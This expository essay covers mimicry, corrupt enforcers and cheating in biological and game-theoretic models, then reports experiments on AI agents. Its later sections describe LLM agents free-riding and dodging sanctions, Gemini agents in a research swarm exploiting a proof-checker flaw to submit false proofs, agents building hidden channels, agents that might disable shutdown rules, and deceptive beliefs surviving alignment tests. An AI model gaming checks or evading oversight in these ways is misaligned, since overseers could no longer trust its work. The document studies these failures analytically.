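Warning colours are a simple example of a signalling game. Some brightly coloured prey are toxic and others are harmless mimics, and a predator must decide whether to attack before it knows which kind it has met. Casey and colleagues used the following payoffs in their simulations, with the predator's payoff first and the prey's second.

| Predator's action | Toxic prey | Harmless mimic |
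|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 0.4, 1.0 | 0.4, 1.0 |
| Attack | 0.1, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.1 |

Let *q* be the proportion of mimics among prey with the signal. Attacking one of these prey gives the predator an average of

0.1(1 − *q*) + 1.2*q* = 0.1 + 1.1*q*,

while avoiding it gives 0.4. The predator therefore does better to avoid the signal when *q* is below about 27%, and to attack when it is higher.

While predators avoid the signal, a harmless animal that copies it gets 1.0 instead of 0.1. If predators attack a fraction *a* of the animals with the signal, and copying it costs *k*, copying is worthwhile when

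0.9(1 − *a*) > *k*.

Mimics do well only while they are rare enough that predators keep avoiding the signal. For every 100 toxic prey, predators should tolerate up to 37 mimics. If there are only 30 harmless prey, all of them can copy the signal and predators still do best to avoid it. If there are 50 and the signal is easy to copy, the number of mimics rises above 37 and predators gain by attacking, so the toxic prey lose their protection too.

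Predators should tolerate more mimics when attacking toxic prey does them more harm. If a predator got −5 instead of 0.1 from attacking toxic prey, it would do best to avoid animals with the signal until 87% of them were mimics. This may help explain why many harmless snakes resemble venomous coral snakes only roughly.

Instead of ignoring the signal, a predator can also refine its test, as some do by tasting prey cautiously before deciding whether to eat it. If tasting always identified mimics, it would raise the predator's average payoff by 0.18 when 40% of the prey were mimics, by 0.08 at 10%, and by only 0.008 at 1%. If the time and risk involved in tasting reduced the payoff by 0.05, tasting would stop being worthwhile once mimics fell below about 6% of the prey, so some mimics would survive.

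### Honest and deceptive mimics

Many species of bees and wasps share black and yellow markings, and all of them can sting. Biologists call this Müllerian mimicry. The shared signal is honest, and it benefits both the insects and their predators because predators have only one pattern to learn. The harmless beetle *Clytus arietis* has similar markings, which is an example of Batesian mimicry. The mimic benefits, but the predator misses a meal and the stinging insects' signal becomes less reliable. In the example above, a second toxic species with 100 members would raise the number of harmless mimics that predators should tolerate from 37 to 75.

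Casey and colleagues simulated predators and prey whose signals had no agreed meaning at the start but could evolve. Each signal was a point in a space of possible features, and each predator avoided any prey whose signal fell close enough to a reference point. Strategies that earned more left more copies, and mutation produced new ones.

When all the prey were toxic, eventually either a mutant prey appeared with a signal that predators already avoided, or a mutant predator appeared that avoided an existing signal. The match benefited both sides and spread within a few generations. When all the prey were harmless, they kept evolving towards the signals that predators avoided, while what the predators avoided kept shifting away from the prey's signals.

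When both kinds of prey were present, deceptive mimics destabilised honest mimicry, which produced the cycle described in the section on protein synthesis. An honest signal could last for hundreds of generations before harmless prey adopted it and predators began to attack regardless of it. But the outcome depended on how predators made decisions, and harmless prey kept the advantage when predators avoided a much wider range of signals.

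The simulated predators could not taste their prey or check a second feature, so the model may exaggerate how easily signals collapse. Casey and colleagues note that few studies have followed such changes over time. They suggest that human society may offer clearer examples, such as banknotes, which need new markings because counterfeiters copy the old ones.

*Deception as mimicry* argues that signalling games tend to give the wrong kind of account of deception, and proposes treating deception as a form of mimicry instead. This objection is about what deception is, so it does not affect the calculation of when a mimic can spread.

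### What keeps a signal honest

A cost keeps a signal honest only if it is higher for dishonest senders, or if they have less to gain. Suppose that attracting a mate is worth 1, and that a display costs a strong male 0.3 and a weak male 1.2. Only strong males gain by displaying. If it cost both 0.3, weak males would display too.

Bukkuri and Adler (2021), in *Viewing Cancer Through the Lens of Corruption*, describe experiments on differences in what animals lose and gain by signalling. When researchers changed the food supply in male birds' territories, the males' singing also changed, because a well-fed male loses less by spending time on song. Nestlings that had gone without food begged more than well-fed ones, because a hungry chick gains more from the next meal.

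A signal can also be hard to fake because it is physically linked to the trait it advertises. *The evolution of barriers to exploitation* gives "index" as one name for an unfakeable signal. A mammal's voice, for example, depends on the size of its vocal folds and so on its body size. But Bukkuri and Adler point out that the link is never perfect, and that selection would favour any trait that made an animal sound larger than it was. If every animal acquired such a trait, listeners could allow for the exaggeration and again tell large animals from small ones.

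Receivers can also check signals against other evidence. In an experiment with Richardson's ground squirrels, one squirrel's alarm calls always accompanied an approaching badger, while another's did not. The other squirrels became more vigilant when they heard the reliable caller. Female paper wasps have black facial markings that indicate their size and dominance. When researchers altered a wasp's markings, rivals attacked her more. The markings can therefore be reliable even if they take little energy to produce, because a wasp that looks stronger than she is faces more attacks.

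*Shibboleth*, a set of simulations of mimicry, found that recognising dishonest signals predicted the outcome better than their cost did. But it leaves mutation and evolutionary game theory to later models, so it doesn't show whether recognition would keep up with evolving mimics.

### Cancer as corrupted signalling

Bukkuri and Adler compare cancer to corruption because a tumour obtains large resources with signals that take little to produce, much as a small bribe can bring a large profit. Normal cells need outside signals before they divide, and internal checks limit how much they gain from extra growth factors. In Burkitt's lymphoma, the growth gene *MYC* stays switched on without those signals. Other cancers lose the gene *Rb*, which lets them grow faster on the same supply of growth factors. Bukkuri and Adler liken such cells to cowbird chicks, which hatch in other birds' nests and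 keep begging and growing long after they have outgrown the hosts' own young.

These mutations change controls within a single cell, so they don't necessarily deceive another cell. The comparison works better for signals between cells, such as those used in cell competition. Versions of a protein called Flower mark cells as fitter or less fit than their neighbours, and precancerous cells can make more of the version that marks them as fitter, whatever their condition. Tumours also cause lasting inflammation, as a wound would, and some of the responding immune cells help new blood vessels grow.

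Blocking one false signal can favour cells that use another. Bukkuri and Adler compare this to election monitoring in Ghana, where fraud fell at polling stations with observers but rose at neighbouring ones without them.

### Cheats that make others contribute

*The evolution of manipulative cheating* models individuals that make others give up some reproduction for the manipulator's benefit, whereas free riders usually just contribute less. As in Frank's model, a member's fitness is its share of the group's resources multiplied by the group's output. Members can invest in selfishness, manipulating others, and suppressing manipulation, all of which reduce the group's output.

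Suppose ten members each have a selfishness of 0.5 and nobody manipulates, so each has a fitness of 0.5. One member then invests 0.2 in manipulation. In the simplest version of the model, its share rises by 20% and the group's output falls from 0.5 to 0.48, so the manipulator's fitness rises to 0.576. The fitness of the other nine falls to about 0.469, because the group produces less and the manipulator takes more of it.

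Models of ordinary free riding predict either that everyone cooperates at a lower level or that cheats and cooperators coexist. When individuals can manipulate each other, they should also differ in how easily they can be exploited. An unusually generous individual may therefore be a victim of manipulation, which a biologist who measured only contributions could miss.

The model also predicts that selfishness falls when a new form of manipulation spreads, because manipulators take part of what selfish members would gain. Selfishness should rise again when suppression evolves. Low relatedness favours selfishness, manipulation and suppression.

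Some observations fit these predictions. Strains of slime mould can evolve resistance to cheats, and strains of *Pseudomonas* differ in how much others can exploit their siderophores. But resistance and vulnerability can have other causes, so researchers would need to identify how one strain changes another's behaviour before calling the effect manipulation.

### Enforcers that cheat

Individuals that punish cheats can be cheats themselves. Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán modelled such corrupt enforcers in *Power and corruption* (2011). Individuals meet in pairs and either cooperate or cheat, and some also punish cheats. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, but corrupt enforcers are powerful enough to suffer less than ordinary cheats when punished.

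*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) restates the model and simulates it with these payoffs. Two cooperators get 2 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing, and punishing takes 0.2 from the punisher. Suppose also that punishment takes 3 from an ordinary cheat and 2 from a corrupt enforcer. The table shows the payoff to the individual named on the left, leaving out honest enforcers for now.

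| | Against a cooperator | Against an ordinary cheat | Against a corrupt enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ordinary cheat | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Corrupt enforcer | 4 | −0.2 | −2.2 |

Corrupt enforcers do well when they are rare, because they exploit cooperators. Once they are common, they mostly meet and punish one another, and cooperators do better. The population settles at 37.5% cooperators and 62.5% corrupt enforcers, each with an average payoff of 0.125. Ordinary cheats cannot invade because they would get −0.375. The enforcers' gains from cheating offset what they lose by punishing others, and this punishment keeps ordinary cheats out.

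Let *p* be the punishment an ordinary cheat suffers, *q* the punishment a corrupt enforcer suffers, *c* the cost of punishing, and *s* what a cooperator loses to a cheat. Cooperators and corrupt enforcers can coexist stably when

*p* > *q* + *c* > *s*.

If punishment hurts ordinary cheats and corrupt enforcers equally, corrupt enforcers do worse because they also lose something by punishing others, so ordinary cheats replace them and punishment disappears. If the enforcers are too powerful, cooperators disappear. In the example, if *q* is reduced from 2 to 0.5, corrupt enforcers lose only 0.7 when they meet one another, while a cooperator that meets one still loses 1. *Egypt Week* (2011), a blog post about the paper, likewise reports that cooperation survives a modest imbalance of power but not a large one.

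Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded that societies should always punish enforcers less than others. A year later, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin challenged this advice, citing evidence that corruption in human societies is associated with lower trust and wellbeing. They added to the model a small benefit that cooperators give anyone who punishes, such as a slight rise in social status. Honest enforcers could then take over and get a payoff of 2 each, sixteen times the average under corruption in the example. Their position was secure when both kinds of cheat lost more from punishment than they gained by cheating a cooperator. Up to 80% of simulated populations that began with nearly all corrupt enforcers ended with honest ones, most often when punishments were harsh and equal.

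The payment was only 0.01 per encounter, much less than the 0.2 that enforcers lost by punishing. Honest enforcers therefore did better than non-punishing cooperators only when ordinary cheats made up less than about 5% of the population. The model also has no strategy that collects the payment without punishing, although individuals would benefit from looking like enforcers if cooperators used appearance to decide whom to reward.

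Insects may provide examples of both outcomes. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin report that in the wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, punishment seems to come mainly from queens and cheating workers. In *Diacamma* ants, workers with inactive ovaries attacked introduced ants with developed ovaries.

*Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* models central authorities that cheats can bribe. It finds that a weaker authority sustains more cooperation because ordinary members then punish cheats too. Punishment may achieve less among people than such models assume. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong and weak players for repeated games. Cheats were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well as cooperating brought no further benefit and sometimes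 provoked retaliation.

### Arms races that settle, cycle or collapse

An arms race can settle when cheats have only one method and their victims can evolve a defence against it. In the model of manipulative cheating, selfishness, manipulation and suppression reached steady levels when there was only one form of manipulation. With two forms, selfishness and manipulation could rise and fall together in cycles, which lasted about 815 generations in one example. These cycles appeared only when relatedness was below about one-sixth and extra investment brought moderately diminishing returns.

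Recombination stopped the cycles by breaking up the combinations of traits that produced them, but it did not stop the arms races driven by new mutations. In those races, each new form of manipulation spread until a suppressor of it evolved, so the races could continue as long as mutation produced new forms.

A mimic can also persist because its victim cannot easily change, as with viruses that imitate a host's tRNA. According to *The evolutionary dynamics between viral mimics and host proteins*, biologists have studied the evolution of viral protein mimicry in detail in only two systems. Both involve immune proteins that evolve quickly, and many other proteins that viruses mimic may evolve under different constraints.

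Recovery from a collapse of cooperation depends on whether rare cooperators gain anything. When a warning signal loses its meaning, a mutant predator that avoids toxic prey does better than its rivals, so a new signal can evolve. Universal cheating in the corruption game is harder to escape, because a lone cooperator loses 1 in every encounter, and a lone corrupt enforcer loses 0.2 each time it punishes a cheat and has no cooperators to exploit.

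## Experiments on cheating and sanctions among AI agents

In the models of corrupt enforcers, researchers specify the possible strategies in advance, and the more profitable ones spread. In experiments with AI agents, the agents find their own strategies, either by trial and error or by reasoning from a written description of the situation. The earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn it more reward. Agents that each learn to increase their own reward usually learn to cheat in one-off games like the public-goods game, so researchers looked for arrangements that would lead to cooperation.

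### Agents that learn to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested whether such agents would learn to punish cheats. Five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game. Each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in someone else's game (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the version. Each agent also had a public reputation, which rose when it cooperated or punished a cheat and fell when it cheated or punished a cooperator. In some versions, agents used these reputations to choose partners.

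Punishing took 10 units of reward from the punisher and 3 from the target, but a punisher whose target had just cheated got some reward back. When it got back 7, for a net loss of 3, no population learned to punish or settled on cooperation. When it got back 12, for a net gain of 2, all of them came to cooperate. In these populations, therefore, reputation and partner choice did not overcome second-order free riding, but directly rewarding punishers with more than they lost did.

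An agent that couldn't tell cheats from cooperators would gain 2 for each cheat it punished and lose 10 for each cooperator. Punishing at random would produce a net gain only if cheats made up more than 10/12 (about 83%) of the population. The agents in the experiment could see what both players had just done, so they did not face this problem. The program also decided which punishments earned the reward. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to act on a perfect cue, but it did not test how they would cope with an unreliable one.

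Even with a perfect cue, the agents mistakenly punished cooperators while they were learning. Under direct punishment, they punished many cooperators at first, but cheating stayed common enough to give them plenty of practice, and they eventually learned to punish only cheats. Under third-party punishment, cooperation rose sooner and further, but the agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that this was because cheats became rare before every agent had learned whom to punish.

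Populations that used both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least in total, because they kept losing reward by punishing cooperators. Populations that used only direct punishment had slightly more cheating but earned the most.

Extra rules may help agents learn whom to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe a 2022 experiment by Raphael Köster and colleagues in which 12 agents collected berries and could punish one another. Agents punished the innocent less often when the environment included "silly rules" that benefited nobody. Dasgupta and Musolesi's explanation is that such rules make a group's norms easier to learn. They point out that the berries were plentiful, so the agents had no conflict between their own interests and the group's.

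### Fishing from a shared lake

More recent experiments use LLM agents, which are large language models that act autonomously. An LLM agent receives the rules of a game as text, called a prompt, and writes its move without having to practise first. Its behaviour therefore depends on its earlier training and on the wording of the prompt.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In one scenario, a lake holds 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, to at most 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses.

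The agents can catch half the fish each month without reducing the stock, which means 10 tons each when the lake is full. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and double to 80. After another month at that rate, the lake holds 40 tons, less than the 60 the agents would take next. They would catch 160 tons in all before the fish ran out, compared with 600 over a year at 10 tons each a month.

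Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this scenario and two equivalent ones, about grazing and pollution. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6, but most models exhausted the resource within a month or two.

These failures were not necessarily cheating. In several models' runs that collapsed in the first month, the agents emptied the lake in nearly equal shares, scoring about 91 out of 100 for equality, so a few were not exploiting the rest. The models were also bad at working out how much they could safely take. When Piatti and colleagues asked them to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time.

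Piatti and colleagues gave each agent one additional sentence, which said that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. This made the resource last four months longer on average. They based the sentence on "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents the result of a calculation they often got wrong, so the improvement may come as much from having the correct number as from moral reasoning.

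The study also tested the effect of a cheat by letting four GPT-4o agents spend three months together, then adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource lasted the full year in a third of runs, compared with just over half without the newcomer, and the equality score fell from 94 to 72. The agents could respond only by talking or by changing their own catches. In one run, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less. Discussion also helped in runs without a newcomer, where removing it increased overuse by 22%.

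These models are now old, and researchers have since given agents in such simulations more ways to govern themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, uses GovSim to study self-governance and cites recent work on elected leaders, reputation and sanctions.

### A public-goods game with optional sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave LLM agents a way to punish. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public-goods game adapted from an experiment with people. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose between a group with sanctions and one without, and then decided how much to contribute to its group's pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members divided it equally.

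Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. If all seven agents join this group and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes away 18. Agents could therefore deter cheats by spending only a few tokens each, as long as several were willing to punish.

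| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Almost none by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
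| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often become free riders, while conventional models tend to cooperate. The pattern is uneven, since o3-mini at its medium setting always contributed more than 5 tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting come from a single run each, while the others are averages of five runs.

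The most cooperative models rarely punished and preferred to reward, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded. But a group without free riders has nobody to punish, so this result doesn't show that rewards kept the agents cooperative. Biologists studying fairy-wrens had the same problem until they prevented some helpers from helping. Researchers could run a similar test on AI agents by forcing one to stop contributing and seeing whether the others punish it.

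The agents that most needed restraining could avoid sanctions by choosing the group without them. About 72% of o1-mini's choices were for that group, and one of its written explanations was that nothing there enforced cooperation and that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Optional sanctions can't deter a cheat that can join a group without them, unless the cooperators leave that group and the cheat has nobody left to exploit.

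The prompt didn't state a goal, so each model had to infer one. A model might contribute nothing if it treated the game as a test of strategy, or everything if it treated it as a test of manners. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly cheated. They ran these checks on only those two models.

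### Mediators, contracts and reputation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a small Qwen model and the older GPT-4o. They had the models play one another in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public-goods game, and instructed each model to maximise its own points.

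When the models played each game once with no further arrangement, all except GPT-4o cheated almost every time. This included models that did not use reasoning, so the contrast reported in 2025 between reasoning and conventional models had largely disappeared. The models had been told to maximise their points, and cheating was the best way to do so. The result shows that they recognise a dominant strategy when given that instruction, but not that they would cheat without it.

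Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each player could see its partner's recent record. The third mechanism used a mediator and the fourth a contract, and in each case the agents made proposals and voted on which one to use.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the last two work. In their version, two cooperators get 2 each and two cheats get 1 each, while a cheat that meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Suppose a mediator offers to play for both players. It will cooperate for both if both accept, but if only one accepts, it will cheat on that player's behalf. When one player accepts, the other therefore gets 2 by accepting too but at most 1 by refusing.

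A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose anyone who cheats a cooperator has to transfer a payoff of 2 to the cooperator. The cheat then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

The table gives average payoffs across all the games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

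| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four kinds of mechanism can sustain full cooperation among self-interested players, although universal cheating remains stable too. Contracts and mediators did best in the experiments because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group, and the agents then only had to accept it and play accordingly. But both mechanisms assume that something reliably carries out the agreement. For example, the contract's payments always went to the right player, and there were no disputes about who had cheated.

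Reputation did worst, partly because the models used the records badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Also telling the models whom a partner had met and how those players had behaved made the results worse. Even an accurate, public cue can therefore fail to protect cooperators if other players respond to it poorly.

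The near-perfect scores in the last column also call for some caution, because the simulation could change how common the six models were but could not produce new strategies. Cooperation therefore survived competition among these models, but it was not tested against newly evolved cheats that might exploit a weakness in the mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times and rely on the combined results. They did not include a mechanism in which players give up some of their own payoff to punish one another.

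### A swarm of agents that cheated on mathematics

In all these experiments, the designers decided in advance what would count as cheating. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes cheating that arose without the researchers planning it. They wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate on research.

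According to *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, The Next Web's news report on the paper, the team ran 100 agents on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The problems ranged from simple exercises to open questions, according to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter that quotes the paper at length. The agents could post on a public board and send one another private messages. Whenever the automatic checker accepted a proof, the system copied it into a shared library, where every agent could study it.

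The library was a public good, since a useful technique in one proof could help agents working on other problems. But the agents were also competing, because the first accepted proof of a conjecture closed that problem to everyone else. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that any attempt to bypass the checker would be detected and earn no credit, but only the checker enforced this warning.

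The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that let it pass off a proof of a trivial statement as a proof of the conjecture. It recorded the method in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. The checker accepted the false proofs, and the system added them to the library. Other agents found them there while looking for useful techniques and worked out how the proofs had passed the checker. By 12:43, the agents had falsely "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

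Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents by how they responded:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Declined to use it at first, then did |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and raised objections |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on genuine proofs without noticing |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 objected and 14 used it. Nobody knows how the other 62 would have responded. The agents all ran on the same model, so the split must come from something else, such as their assigned mathematical personas, what each had read by then, or chance.

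### Why some agents converted

In their written reasoning, the converts gave several explanations. They had seen false proofs enter the library without penalty, and one wrote that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". They also saw that honest work was being wasted, because an agent could spend a long time on a genuine proof only for another agent to close the problem with a false one.

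This pressure was strong. The 34 problems disappeared in about 27 minutes. If they went at a steady rate and in random order, an agent that needed another 20 minutes to finish a proof had only about a one in four chance that its problem would still be open. One agent that had switched to cheating saw the supply shrinking and wrote that it needed to cheat faster.

As in the public-goods game, cheats did better than honest agents in the same group. But here each false proof also reduced what honest agents could still earn, so cheating became more attractive as it spread. Keeping each problem open for later proofs would have weakened the pressure to cheat without anyone having to identify a cheat.

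The written explanations fit these incentives, but they don't prove what caused the behaviour, because an LLM's stated reasons can differ from the process that produced its answer. Researchers could test whether the race mattered by repeating the run with problems that stay open after the first accepted proof.

### Why the whistleblowers could not stop it

The whistleblowers had good evidence. One examined the library, worked out that the proofs were false and privately warned three others. Another built a small test to confirm the flaw, but warned everyone on the public board instead of exploiting the flaw, reported it to the organisers and left the simulation. Others boycotted the work, demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats, or proposed ways to repair the checker. Clark reports that even some converts sent in technical descriptions of the flaw.

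None of this stopped the false proofs. The agents sent their complaints through a channel that they believed reached the organisers directly, but nobody was reading it during the run. They had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library, reopen a problem or penalise the agent responsible. An objector could refuse to cheat, but this left more problems for the cheats to claim.

The agents in the swarm could therefore detect cheating but not sanction it. Warnings can still work without formal powers if enough agents respond by avoiding the cheats. But in this system an agent could submit a false proof without anyone's cooperation, so losing the others' goodwill did not hinder it.

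The Next Web calls the objections spontaneous because nobody had told the agents to police one another. The audits and boycotts were spontaneous in that sense, but the agents had been told that cheating was forbidden and would be punished. An agent that reported a violation may have been following the spirit of those instructions. At least one whistleblower also guessed that the problems were a test of how agents would behave, so its response may be weak evidence of what it would do if it did not suspect a test.

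### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

Paglieri and colleagues argue that a better checker would not have been enough, because repairing one flaw after another favours cheats, who can search quickly and persistently for the next. They draw instead on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. She found that lasting arrangements tend to let users help make the rules and monitor one another. They also tend to have accessible ways to settle disputes, and penalties that start small and increase for repeated offences.

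On this view, agents should also have been able to challenge a proof after the checker had accepted it into the library, and someone should have been able to remove the proof and penalise the cheat. Small first penalties would suit such a system because they reduce the harm from a false alarm, so an enforcer can act on weaker evidence.

Paglieri and colleagues also advise against cutting off communication to solve the problem. The whistleblowers found the false proofs through the same library that spread the flaw, and they used messages to warn others. The Next Web adds that agents in other incidents built hidden channels when they had no official ones. People and other agents can at least inspect open channels.

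This is a reasonable diagnosis, but the study did not test the remedy, because no group of agents had the power to remove proofs or impose penalties. Such powers could also create corrupt enforcers. The 14 agents that used the flaw might have voted to keep one another's false proofs or challenged genuine ones, and the 62 that had noticed nothing might have sided with or against them.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, but does not give the number of runs or the share of agents that cheated in each. The percentages in the table therefore describe one run of one model with one set of instructions. A useful next experiment would give some swarms a working complaints system and others the power to remove false proofs themselves, with the same flaw in each. It would also need to count the genuine proofs that agents removed by mistake.

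## How far the biological comparison carries over to AI agents

Ostrom's rules come from human communities, but other writers have compared AI systems with genomes, bodies and evolving populations. These comparisons hold only to the extent that the conditions a biological mechanism needs to work also exist among AI agents.

### Parts of a model that resist training

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) in the direction that reduces its errors. Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, suggests that part of a network could persist at the expense of the whole, as a meiotic driver does in a genome. That part might be a circuit (a group of connected weights) that gradient descent leaves alone because changing it would increase the errors. She calls the idea speculative.

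A driving allele spreads by getting into more gametes than its rival, but a circuit in a neural network has no rival copies to displace. Training would also be expected to keep a circuit whose removal raises errors, as it would any useful circuit. The circuit would resemble a cheat only if the network could perform better without it once the other weights had readjusted.

Elmore concedes that gradient descent has no direct equivalent of recombination, which she considers the main safeguard against selfish genes. Recombination keeps changing the other genes an allele is inherited with, so in the long run an allele spreads most by helping to build a fit organism. A circuit, by contrast, keeps the same surrounding circuits throughout training. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step, has a little of the same effect as recombination, but it doesn't exchange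 parts between networks. The comparison therefore gives more support to the claim that training lacks a safeguard than to the claim that networks contain cheating circuits.

### Outside monitors and mutual reporting

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, compares two ways to police a group. Outside monitors can watch the agents, much as police forces watch a society and T cells watch a body, or the agents can report on one another. He thinks mutual reporting can work well where trust is high. But he warns that a central authority could take it over, and that it could turn into bullying, which has more ways to develop in more complex groups. He offers arguments for this but no experiment.

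Mutual reporting works only if agents have a reason to report. Honeybee workers benefit from destroying one another's eggs because they are, on average, more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. An AI agent gains nothing by reporting a cheat unless its designers reward it for doing so. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes paying a bounty when an overseer confirms a report. The paper warns that agents might file false reports against competitors, and that checking them all could overwhelm the system.

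Designers can discourage weak reports by penalising those that the overseer rejects. If an agent gains 1 point for a confirmed report and loses 9 for a rejected one, it can expect to gain from reporting only if it is more than 90% sure that the overseer will confirm the report. Designers can therefore choose how much evidence a report needs, whereas in an insect colony a suitable threshold has to evolve through natural selection. The scheme still depends on the overseer being able to recognise a true report.

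Burgess also recommends building programmed death into agents, like that of cells in a body. A shutdown rule that exists only in an agent's instructions has the same weakness as p53, because the agent it restrains might disable it. Designers can avoid this by putting the rule in a separate system that the agent can't change.

### Models selected by imperfect tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats successive AI models as an evolving population. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value (the good or harm it does in the world) and a signal (its effect on the model's score in an alignment test). A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores leave more descendants, while true value has no effect on reproduction.

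In the simplest version, value and signal follow bell curves with a correlation of *ρ*. Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π).

Before selection, deceptive beliefs, which score well on the test but are harmful, make up 25% of all beliefs when test scores are unrelated to value (*ρ* = 0), about 10% at *ρ* = 0.8, and none at *ρ* = 1. Eicher ran each setting 50 times. At *ρ* = 0, selection raised the average share to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that scored badly, and half of those that scored well were harmful. At *ρ* = 1, there were still none after selection. Even at *ρ* = 0.8, some deceptive beliefs could become fixed, meaning that every model in the population held them.

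Another version drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied a tenth of the beliefs, about 32% of those in the final population were deceptive. The other clusters also contained some beliefs that scored well and did harm, so the share of deceptive beliefs didn't necessarily triple.

Eicher then tried several remedies. Making the test track true value more closely over time cut the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points but also lowered the models' scores. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs on its own lowered true value. Combining both remedies with mutation cut the deceptive share by about 9 points and raised true value. Eicher concludes that this combination also improved scores, but the paper's statistical test showed no significant change.

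The simulation resembles mimicry, with *ρ* as the reliability of the cue. Its result depends on the assumption that harm never affects which models reproduce. A pea plant avoids relying on a cue by responding to the nitrogen that its root bacteria supply. Developers could likewise test what a model achieves, but some harm appears only after people start using it.

### Selection by developers and users

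In biology, a cheat spreads by leaving more descendants. AI agents generally don't reproduce by themselves. Developers decide which models to train further, and users decide which to adopt. The role of developers and users is closer to that of the sorting machine in the droplet experiments, which kept only droplets that glowed. An agent that exploits other agents becomes more common only if the exploitation also improves whatever developers and users select for.

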